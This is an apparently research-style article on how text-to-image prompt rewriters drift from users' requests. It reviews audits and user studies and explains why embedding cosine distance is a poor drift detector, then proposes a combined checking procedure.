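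Additions that are compatible with the request never count against a rewrite. For example, RATTPO's search with ImageReward rewrote "A car drives on a road" to describe a classic cream-colored car in the Mediterranean countryside, with olive trees, lavender fields and distant villages. The rewrite still has a car on a road, so it passes. RATTPO looks for such details because, under its instructions, each guess should name an aspect of the picture that the request left open or that could be refined.

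The audit covered two sets of 64 prompts. The first contains the short ChatGPT sentences that Yun and colleagues used to test PAG. ImageReward chose among the rewrites of these prompts. The second set comes from PartiPrompts, a collection of test prompts for image models, and DSG chose among the rewrites. Kim and colleagues started with 185 PartiPrompts about positions, quantities, fine details and complex scenes, and kept the 64 on which their image model, SDXL-Turbo, had the lowest DSG scores.

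On the short prompts, Promptist changed three relations, and PAG changed one entity, four attributes, two counts and one relation. The judge found no drift in the other methods it checked on these prompts. The next table shows how many of the 64 hard prompts had each kind of drift. All the methods in the rows below PAG use a large language model without training it.

| Method | Style | Entities | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
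|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| PAG | 10 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 20 |
| OPT2I (sees which questions failed) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OPRO (sees its best prompts so far) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OPRO with a description of the scorer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 160 paraphrases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EvoPrompt-DE (mixes earlier prompts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GEPA (revises a prompt using its score) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
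| RATTPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entity drift was 15.6% for Promptist, 37.5% for PAG and 0% to 1.6% for the other methods. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 9% to 26% for Promptist and 27% to 50% for PAG, but both are far above zero. A measured rate of 0% doesn't rule out drift, because a method that drifts on 4.6% of such prompts has a 5% chance of showing none on 64 of them.

Some of the rates are also too low because "not applicable" is scored as no drift. For example, PAG changed the count in 7 of the 64 prompts, or 10.9%. If only 20 of the 64 specified a count, the rate for those prompts would be 35%.

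The average DSG score did not reveal these problems. It was 0.475 for the original prompts, 0.552 for Promptist's rewrites and 0.508 for PAG's, so both rewriters appeared to improve fidelity. One reason is that each rewriter generated 16 rewrites per prompt, and Kim and colleagues kept the highest-scoring one. Another may be that the image model was already failing on these prompts. If SDXL-Turbo rarely draws the raccoon's garbage bag, leaving the bag out of the rewrite barely lowers the score on that question and may make the hat and cane easier to draw.

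### Why Promptist and PAG drifted more

Promptist and PAG differ from the other seven methods in many ways, so we can't tell whether the reward for beauty is to blame. Both are small, old GPT-2 models trained first on gallery prompts and then with a reward whose relevance term is capped. Neither receives an instruction to preserve meaning. They also had 16 candidates to choose from, while the other methods had 160.

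The hard prompts were also unfamiliar to PAG, which Yun and colleagues trained on prompts from Lexica, DiffusionDB and COCO. The ChatGPT sentences weren't in its training data either, but they read much like COCO captions, whereas the raccoon request is three sentences long and lists several objects.

Longer requests also contain more details to lose, but that alone probably doesn't explain PAG's result. Suppose a short prompt has two entities, a hard one has six, and PAG loses each entity with the same probability. One failure in 64 short prompts implies a loss rate of about 0.8% per entity. At that rate, PAG would drift on about 3 of the 64 hard prompts, but it drifted on 24.

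The missing instruction can't explain everything, either. EvoPrompt-DE starts from paraphrases, but in the next 19 generations its template contains only instructions to mix and mutate earlier prompts. It includes neither an instruction to preserve meaning nor the original prompt. Even so, the judge found no entity drift and only three other changes. Selection may have removed many of the bad mutations, because a new prompt replaces its parent only if it scores higher, and the score depends on the original request.

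Other work suggests that a larger model isn't enough to keep rewrites faithful. Chen and colleagues' aesthetics rewriter has 70 billion parameters and still contradicted some requests. Liu and colleagues compared versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. Without further training, its rewrites produced pictures that scored 58.2% on questions about the request, compared with 60.3% for the original prompts. After SFT and DPO on rewrites selected for faithfulness, the score rose to 65.6%. GPT-4o answered the questions, and the two other evaluators produced the same ranking. With two other base models, rewriting without further training gave mixed results.

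So what a rewriter learns from matters at any size. Promptist's and PAG's reward is therefore a plausible cause of their drift, but the audit can't separate its effect from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because it doesn't include their SFT models from before reward training. Auditing those models on the same 64 prompts would show how many of PAG's 24 cases were already present at that stage.

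### Checking the judge

Kim and colleagues say that the judge's findings on Promptist agree with their own manual inspection, but they don't report how many rewrites they inspected or how often the judge agreed with them. They also didn't repeat the drift audit with a second judge.

RATTPO raised the DSG score by 0.175 when GPT-6 Luna, which had also guided the search, answered the questions, and by 0.131 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered them. About a quarter of the gain therefore depended on using the same model for the search and the evaluation.

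Checking an AI judge of drift against people is harder when almost none of the rewrites drift. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) compared a language model's scores for rewritten texts with human scores on 40 cases. People were more lenient than the model, but both ranked the three methods in the same order. Chance-adjusted agreement among the human annotators was lower on whether a rewrite preserved the original, because nearly all the rewrites got high marks.

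Two people can agree on almost every rewrite without agreeing on which ones drifted. If each finds one drifted rewrite among 64 but they pick different ones, they agree on 62 of 64, or 97%. Two people who each marked one at random would agree about as often, so Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is slightly below zero. A useful check of Kim and colleagues' judge would therefore include many of PAG's drifted rewrites, so that comparison with human labels could reveal both drift the judge missed and false alarms.

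### A target picture and a hidden rewriter

Even a perfect judge couldn't tell from the two texts whether the user wanted olive trees. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by giving participants a known goal. Each participant saw a target picture and wrote prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible. The latest version of the study, in the journal *Information Systems Research*, adds a second experiment, on logo design.

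The first experiment took place in December 2023. Jahani and colleagues recruited 2,059 people online and analyzed 18,560 prompts from the 1,893 who met the study's requirements. Each person received one of 15 stock images, from business, graphic design or architectural photography, and had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best picture was in the top 20%.

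Participants were randomly assigned one of three systems and weren't told which. Some used DALL·E 2, which takes prompts as written. Others used DALL·E 3 as OpenAI supplied it to developers, which by default passed every prompt to GPT-4. GPT-4 usually added detail or restructured the wording before the image model received the prompt. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI also used such rewriting in ChatGPT for safety and moderation, so not every change was meant to improve the picture.

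For the third group, Jahani and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. This greatly reduced the rewriting but didn't eliminate it, so they were comparing full rewriting with a little rewriting. The true effect of rewriting, whether good or bad, is probably somewhat larger than the measured difference.

They generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the cosine similarity between each picture's CLIP embedding and the target's. Unlike the CLIP score used elsewhere, this measure compares two pictures. Repeating the analysis with DreamSim, a similarity measure that better matches human perception, gave consistent results.

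People using DALL·E 3 with little rewriting got 0.0164 closer to the target than people using DALL·E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224). With full rewriting, the advantage was 0.0069. Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the benefit of the newer image model (confidence interval 40% to 76%).

The percentage sounds large because the total gain was small. The gain was 0.0164, or about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting reduced it by about 0.11 standard deviations. That loss is still slightly larger than the gain from running the same DALL·E 2 prompts on DALL·E 3, which was 0.0084, or about 0.10 standard deviations.

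When Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed phrasing in ways that didn't suit the task. Kim and colleagues' judge would pass most such additions. But for someone trying to copy a picture of an empty road, an added row of olive trees is a mistake, even if it contradicts nothing in the prompt.

The rewriter may also have done harm indirectly, because people whose prompts GPT-4 is secretly changing have a harder time learning which words produce which results. DALL·E 3 users whose prompts were rewritten little gradually learned to write longer and more precise prompts, which accounted for about half of their advantage over DALL·E 2 users. To separate the two effects, one could run the prompts that the full-rewriting group typed, without rewriting them. If the pictures were then as close to the targets as the other DALL·E 3 group's,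 all the harm would have come from the changes to individual prompts. Jahani and colleagues didn't run this test, since they reran prompts only from the other two groups.

The experiment doesn't link unrequested changes to preference training, because GPT-4 was following instructions to rewrite and the study gives no evidence that it was trained on image preference scores. It does show that unrequested changes can take people further from a picture they want. A judge that compares only the original prompt and the rewrite can't measure that harm.

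*Boogu-Image-0.1* argues that rewriting "can only help and never hurt" if it sticks to translating the user's intent. To improve counting, its rewriter turns "five apples" into a structured description that includes positions. This may well get five apples into the picture, but a user who already had an arrangement in mind would benefit only if the rewriter happened to choose the same one.

### When any good logo will do

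When participants have a target picture to match, any detail the rewriter adds may be wrong. This is stricter than ordinary use, since many people who ask for a car on a road have no particular road in mind. The logo experiment, from the summer of 2025, is closer to ordinary use. Its 1,857 participants each designed a logo from a short brief. One brief required a Vermont brewery's logo to include a pine tree, hops and barley.

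GPT-4.1 nano chose which of two logos better satisfied the brief, and Jahani and colleagues converted nearly 21 million of these choices into quality scores. Rewriting raised DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 3.2%, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%, so the experiment found no clear effect. The abstract's statement that well-aligned rewriting "can modestly improve performance" is stronger than this result supports.

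The logo scores also don't measure drift from what participants typed. The judge assessed how well each logo met the brief, so if a participant asked for a minimalist pine tree and GPT-4 rewrote the request to ask for an ornate crest, the crest could still win.

Jahani and colleagues also had people judge about 19,000 pairs of logos. Agreement was often poor, and for several briefs no better than chance. This is a problem for preference training too, since a scorer trained on human choices in such tasks has little consistent preference to learn. When the task is to reproduce a target, evaluators at least have a shared standard.

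### Goals that the image model can reach

Another drawback was that DALL·E might have been unable to reproduce some of the stock images, whatever people wrote. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, 2025) removed that uncertainty by generating each goal picture with the same model participants would use. Across ten image models, 277 people had five attempts at each of 554 goals.

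Other people then rated the results and found 60% of them unsatisfactory. The fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raters also judged that 54% of the first prompts described the goal better than they described the picture the model had drawn. So people had often described what they wanted reasonably well, but the image model hadn't drawn it.

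*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* reports more positive results for prompt refinement. In its user study, adjusting prompts significantly improved the match with target images, by both human and automatic measures.

Vafa and colleagues also tested a language model as a rewriter without giving it the goal. It received only each person's first prompt and wrote variations of it. With as many attempts as the person had, its best picture achieved 52% of the person's improvement, and with 20 attempts it achieved 87%.

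This result supports automatic rewriting less than it seems to, because it depends on picking the picture closest to the goal. Even if the rewrites were no better than the first prompt on average, some would produce closer pictures by luck. For instance, the best of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Users could benefit from this if they saw all the pictures and chose one, but not if a system silently rewrote their prompt once.

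Letting the user choose did work well in another experiment with 500 people and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Participants who edited their prompts ended closer to the goal than they started 55% of the time. Others wrote one prompt, then repeatedly chose between their current picture and two suggested variations. When reinforcement learning controlled how large the variations were, these participants ended closer 74% of the time. The system could still add things that nobody requested, but users could reject them.

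Another way to involve the user is to ask before adding anything. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that asks users what they want and writes the prompt from their answers. Participants in its user study came up with their own design ideas, which is more realistic than copying a picture but leaves no target image for other people to check the result against.

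None of these studies tested a rewriter trained on preference scores. Researchers could do so without recruiting anyone new, because Jahani and colleagues released their data, including thousands of prompts that people wrote for known targets. They could run each prompt through an SFT rewriter and its DPO version, use one image model to generate images from the original and both rewrites, and measure which came closest to the target. A judge could also mark contradictions and additions separately in each rewrite, which would show how much each kind of drift harms the result.

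## Embedding distance tested as a drift detector

Human labels and judge models are too slow or expensive for jobs such as screening every rewrite a busy service produces. Embedding distance takes very little compute, because a frozen encoder only has to turn two texts into vectors. Mohamed and colleagues formally define drift using a cosine distance and a threshold τ. This definition can serve as a detector only if drifted rewrites are mostly further from the original prompt than faithful ones.

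### Setting the threshold

No value of τ suits every encoder, because encoders spread texts out by very different amounts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random pairs of Reddit comments. The average cosine similarity was 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, which was not trained to compare sentences. It was 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, which were both built for that purpose. A distance of 0.07 is therefore almost the average distance between random comments under DeBERTa, but less than a tenth of it under mpnet.

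Some guidance still uses fixed thresholds. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a recommendation to treat a cosine distance of 0.15 as meaningful drift. If prompts behave like the Reddit comments, a rewrite on a completely different subject would usually score below 0.15 under DeBERTa, so the test would miss it.

The alternative is to calibrate. People read a sample of prompts and rewrites and label each rewrite faithful or drifted, without seeing the distances. They need to agree first on whether additions count. The developer then plots the distances of the two groups on the same axis. Here are invented counts for 200 faithful and 100 drifted rewrites:

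| Distance from original prompt | Faithful | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 70 | 15 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.20 or more | 10 | 25 |

Flagging everything at 0.10 or above catches 75 of the 100 drifted rewrites and raises false alarms on 70 of the 200 faithful ones. Whether that is a good cut depends on what each mistake costs and how common drift is in real use. If p is the share of rewrites that drift in use, the expected cost per rewrite is

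cost(τ) = p · C_miss · miss rate(τ) + (1 − p) · C_alarm · false-alarm rate(τ)

Suppose that 10% of rewrites drift and that each false alarm costs one unit of staff time. For 1,000 rewrites, the invented counts give:

| Flag at or above | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 630 | 730 | 660 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 315 | 565 | 390 |
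| 0.15 | 50 | 135 | 635 | 285 |
| 0.20 | 75 | 45 | 795 | 270 |
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |

When the penalty for a miss is 10, the best of these cutoffs is 0.10, although only 75 of the 390 rewrites it flags have drifted. When the penalty is 3, the best cutoff is 0.20, and the total penalty is only 10% lower than with no detector.

The developer should choose the distance cutoff on one set of labeled examples and measure its errors on another, preferably with prompts from a different source. With only 100 drifted examples, a measured miss rate of 25% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 34%.

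### Changed numbers, negations and relations

The invented counts are based on the assumption that drifted rewrites tend to be further from the user's request in embedding space. Tests on real encoders show that this assumption often fails when changing only a word or two changes the meaning.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 text encoders on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. With single-digit whole numbers, which are the most relevant to image prompts, the average was 55.9% and the best encoder reached 62.5%. This task is harder than detecting that "two" has become "three", because it requires comparing quantities, but the results give little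 reason to trust embedding distance to detect a change in the number of objects a user asked for.

Embedding distance also handles negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that most general-purpose encoders do not place a sentence clearly closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the SONAR encoder, in which two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

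One negation is a small part of a long sentence, but even for a single concept, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the embedding by only 31% of its length. If the two vectors have equal length, that is a cosine distance of about 0.05, which most of the cutoffs in the table would classify as faithful.

Changing a spatial relation can shift the embedding even less. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, wrote captions of up to five short sentences and changed one detail in each caption. When they changed a relation, such as "on" to "beneath", the CLIP text embeddings of the two captions had an average similarity of 0.992. When they changed a colour, the average was 0.943, though a colour change sometimes affected several sentences. They also swapped subject and object, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A classifier trained on the embeddings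 told the original order from the swapped one only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

This weakness has been known since *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), which found that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reproduced the result. In its test, CLIP is given a picture of, for example, an orange square and a blue triangle, and has to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time on three sets of such pictures.

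But Koishigarina and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the text embeddings alone, which identified almost perfectly which colour belonged to which object. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise separated captions from their negations with a linear classifier inside CLIP's text encoder. So an embedding can contain information that barely affects the cosine. The cosine depends on how far the whole vector turns, and changing a detail that matters greatly to the user may turn it very little. A developer concerned about one kind of drift might do better to train a classifier for it on the same embeddings.

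### A drift guard that approved every rewrite

Frias tested a detector of this kind in a working software system. To check whether a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning, the detector measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two versions and raised an alarm if it exceeded 0.4. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it approved all 71. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" but had a similarity of 0.9608 to the original.

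Changing the threshold would not have made embedding distance a good detector. The broken rewrites had similarities from 0.832 to 0.9997, and the faithful ones from 0.869 to 0.993. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of broken rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones passed) never exceeded 0.58. Changed quantities and units were among the hardest changes to detect. In the separately written test set, a rewrite with a changed quantity was further from its original than a faithful rewrite was in only about 7% of comparisons.

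Embedding distance mostly tracked word overlap, which Frias measured as the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. People can reverse an instruction by changing one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. Reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full paraphrases about 0.06.

When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same overlap, the two best encoders placed the reversal further away in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But the best threshold shifted with the amount of overlap, typically by 0.26 in cosine similarity, so no single threshold worked for both lightly and heavily reworded texts. Frias also fitted a formula combining similarity and overlap to these matched texts, then tested it on the drift guard's two test sets. It scored 0.750 on the first set and 0.533, close to chance, on the second,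 which was written separately.

These test sets were small and contained short software and clinical instructions, labelled by one annotator. The problem with overlap should still matter for prompt rewriters. Promptist usually repeats the request and appends a suffix, while a large language model may reword everything. The language model's rewrites could be farther from the requests on average and still be more faithful than Promptist's.

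### Length, and the part of the prompt CLIP never reads

Rewrites are usually much longer than the original prompts, and length alone can change similarity. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and compared them with one another. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 under DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, but barely changed under mpnet. A longer text therefore needs its own baseline for what counts as unrelated.

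In that test, though, both texts in each pair got longer together. When a prompt is compared with its rewrite, only one of them is long, and the evidence on unequal lengths is mixed. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one dimension of SONAR's vectors has a correlation of −0.956 with text length, and suggests that this might make texts of unequal length look less similar. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no such dimension in the encoder it examined and concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift similarity much. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that effects blamed on length may come from how encoders combine word vectors and from changes of subject within a longer text.

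A developer could check how much distance comes from length alone by repeating the original prompt until it is as long as the rewrite, then measuring how far the repeated version lies from the original. Repetition adds no content, so any distance comes from length. Repetition can have odd effects of its own, though. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) found that the similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when each question was repeated many times. As a second control, a person could write a longer version that adds no content, which would be slower but closer to a real rewrite.

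Rewording also affects CLIP. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) changed the wording of image searches and checked how many of the same pictures came back. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the results heavily, and shuffling the words had less effect. A detector based on CLIP could therefore flag a faithful paraphrase and pass a rewrite that swaps who does what.

CLIP's standard text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, two of which mark the beginning and end. If a rewrite has 120 tokens, the last 45 have no effect on its embedding, so a contradiction of the request there would not change the distance. Long-CLIP accepts longer texts, but it can give similar embeddings to long captions that describe different things. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) shows pairs of captions for different pictures, such as two different white horses, with Long-CLIP similarities of 0.93 to 0.97.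 The paper selected these pairs because they were unusually close, so they illustrate how high the score can go for the wrong picture.

### A similarity of 0.84 to 0.92

*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) reports text similarity as evidence that altered prompts keep their meaning. DiSCO is a safety method with no preference training. When an image model produces an unsafe picture, DiSCO adds 12 tokens to the end of the prompt and tries again. A language model proposes the tokens one at a time, the image model generates a picture for each option, and a frozen CLIP image encoder compares the pictures with examples of safe and unsafe output. The search keeps the tokens whose pictures are most like the safe examples and least like the unsafe ones.

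Across four sets of attack prompts and five systems, the average CLIP text similarity between the original and extended prompts was between 0.84 and 0.92. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DiSCO preserves the original meaning. But DiSCO's search selects each suffix for its effect on the picture. On one set of prompts, DiSCO cut the share of unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 76.7% to 50.6%, and the text similarity was 0.88. Removing nudity that a prompt specifies is what a safety filter is for, but it changes the requested content, and a high text similarity doesn't show whether that content survived.

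A high score is also expected because the method keeps every word of the original prompt. Interpreting 0.88 requires comparing it with the similarity after other changes, such as adding 12 random tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested random suffixes in another experiment, where 73.2% of initially unsafe prompts stayed unsafe, compared with 63.1% for chosen suffixes, but they don't report text similarity for the random ones. If that similarity were also about 0.88, the score would mostly reflect the presence of a suffix.

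The captions that Garg and Shani altered by reversing a spatial relation scored 0.992, higher than any of the DiSCO averages. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of CLIP and different texts, and measured similarity at slightly different points in the encoder. Still, a similarity of 0.9 clearly doesn't prove that the meaning is intact.

Embedding distance also doesn't prove that the meaning has changed. The distances run from 0.08 to 0.16. With α = 8 and the same encoder, Sem-DPO would heavily discount such rewrites, giving them weights between 0.53 and 0.28, even though Zhang and colleagues consider them faithful. Zhang and colleagues do mention that the suffix occasionally causes drift by bringing in familiar subjects such as Minions, the film characters. They suggest adding a constraint on meaning to the search.

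### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that the cosine between learned vectors may have no fixed value. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for certain linear recommendation models in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* These models predict whether a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. With one common form of regularisation, training fixes the dot products but not the scale of each dimension.

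For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we double the first dimension of every item vector and halve the second, and do the reverse to every user vector, all the dot products between users and items stay the same, so the model makes identical predictions. But the item vectors are now (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their cosine is 0.88.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective and disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for CLIP and the usual sentence encoders. Stretching one dimension would then change the lengths, which the objective doesn't allow. The proof skips cases in which stretching one dimension and shrinking another leaves the length unchanged, but this would have to happen for every text at once, which is unlikely with varied data. Steck and colleagues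 had themselves proposed training on cosine similarity as a remedy. They expected deep models to have similar problems but tested only linear ones.

Bouhsine's reply is convincing on the narrow point about CLIP, but it goes further and says that the scores of sentence encoders reflect genuine semantic relationships. That doesn't follow, because a score can have one definite value and still measure drift poorly. The score of 0.992 for a reversed relation isn't arbitrary in the sense that Steck and colleagues describe, but a detector using it would still miss the reversal.

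### Why the checking encoder should be a different one

Using the same encoder to train a rewriter and to check it for drift makes the encoder's errors look like progress. Suppose a rewriter produces five equally faithful rewrites, and the encoder's distances contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Picking the rewrite with the smallest distance lowers the measured drift by about 0.023 on average, with no gain in fidelity. A second encoder with unrelated errors would show no improvement. Training repeats this kind of selection over thousands of prompts, so the rewriter can learn whatever wording the first encoder wrongly scores as closer to the request.

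The repeated questions, whose similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.42, show that a prompt rewriter could exploit a frozen text encoder, but there is no direct evidence that one has learned to do so. The nearest experiment is *PEO* (Margaryan, Wan and Tuytelaars, 2025), which adjusts the prompt's embedding directly instead of rewriting the words. Its objective rewards a high aesthetic score, a match between the picture and the adjusted embedding, and closeness to the original embedding. Because the method directly optimises the aesthetic score, the evaluation includes a second quality measure.

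When Margaryan and colleagues removed the two similarity terms, the average CLIP score against the original prompt stayed at 0.27. Yet in a published example, "photo of avatar aang", the picture no longer showed the named character. The average CLIP score can therefore stay the same even when an image loses the main subject of the request. This result doesn't demonstrate exploitation of CLIP, since the score was equally high with and without the similarity terms.

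Switching encoders doesn't fix the weaknesses they share. Frias replaced the drift guard's encoder with the one that did best in the matched comparisons, and the guard still performed slightly worse than chance. A useful second check should therefore use a different method as well as a different model.

### How the other checks work

The CLIP score between the generated image and the original prompt can detect problems that appear only in the image, but CLIP has difficulty matching colours to objects.

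A question-based check is more specific. DSG uses a language model to split the original prompt into small facts and turn each into a yes-or-no question. For two red apples on a plate, the questions might be whether there are apples, whether there are two, whether they are red, whether there is a plate, and whether the apples are on it. A vision model then answers the questions about the picture. DSG records which questions depend on others, so a picture without a plate gets no credit for having apples on the plate. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

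A picture of three red apples on a plate should score four out of five, and the failed question shows what is wrong. But if the vision model wrongly answers "no" 5% of the time, a perfect picture has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten questions, so it is important to ask the same questions about pictures made from the original prompt.

Textual entailment needs no picture. An entailment model takes two texts and decides whether the first guarantees the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Running it in both directions separates lost content from added content, which a cosine distance can't do because it is the same in either direction. For a request for two red apples on a plate, the correct answers are:

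| Rewrite | Does the rewrite guarantee the request? | Does the request guarantee the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|
| A plate holding exactly two apples, both of them red | Yes | Yes |
| Red apples on a plate | No, the number is missing | Yes |
| Three red apples on a plate | Contradicts it | Contradicts it |
| Two red apples on a white plate beside a silver knife | Yes | No, the colour of the plate and the knife are new |

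These answers treat "two" as "exactly two". In strict logic, a plate with three apples also has two apples on it, so the developer should add "exactly" to both texts before comparing them. Nearly every rewrite will fail in the second direction, because rewriters are meant to add detail. Testing each statement in the rewrite separately gives a list of additions, which is more useful than one verdict on the whole text.

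Entailment fits the problem well in theory, but the evidence for it is weak. The one entailment model that Frias tried scored 0.831 on the first set of drift-guard texts and 0.533 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) on the separately written set. Chance is 0.5. Image prompts may be even harder for these models because they are often strings of phrases instead of sentences.

A judge model, like the one in the audit by Kim and colleagues, can handle fragments and explain its decisions, but its results depend on the rules it receives.

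| Check | What it compares | What it tends to miss | Cost per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Prompt and rewrite | Changes of a word or two | Two encoder runs |
| CLIP score | Prompt and picture | Swapped attributes, most additions | One picture and two encoder runs |
| Questions (DSG) | Prompt and picture | Additions that no question mentions | Pictures, plus one answer per question |
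| Entailment both ways | Prompt and rewrite | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of text | Two runs of a small model per statement |
| Judge model | Prompt and rewrite | Anything its rules permit | One language-model call |

### A combined procedure

The text checks find changes to the prompt before image generation can obscure them, and the picture checks show whether those changes affected what the user received. A developer can combine them as follows.

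1. Collect several hundred held-out prompts. Include numbers, negations, spatial relations and named characters, as well as very short requests that invite additions. Write down which additions count as drift, and have people check the DSG questions once so that every version of the system faces the same ones.
2. Generate pictures from the untouched prompts, from the SFT model's rewrites and from the rewrites after preference training. Use the same image model, settings and random seeds. Draw a second set from the untouched prompts with new seeds, to show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
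3. Have a judge model list every contradiction, omission and addition in each rewrite, quoting the words responsible. Run entailment on the individual statements as a second opinion.
4. Measure embedding distance with an encoder that played no part in training or in choosing the preference pairs. Report it beside the distances for unrelated prompts, repeated prompts and faithful paraphrases of similar length. Use it to pick out extreme cases for people to read, and never to clear a rewrite as faithful.
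5. Answer the DSG questions for all the pictures, with a vision model that didn't supply the training reward.
6. Give people every rewrite on which the checks disagree, plus a random sample of those that passed everything. Without the random sample, nobody would find out about drift that all the automatic checks miss.
7. Compare the stages prompt by prompt. Suppose that out of 400 prompts, 30 pass with the user's own words but fail after SFT, and 10 do the opposite. If SFT made no difference, so uneven a split would occur about once in 450 tries. If preference training then repairs 18 of the failures and causes 4 new ones, most of the drift came from SFT and preference training reduced it.
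8. Count how often each addition appears across unrelated prompts, to find habits that nobody planted. A test with a planted addition can then show which stage of training passes habits on.
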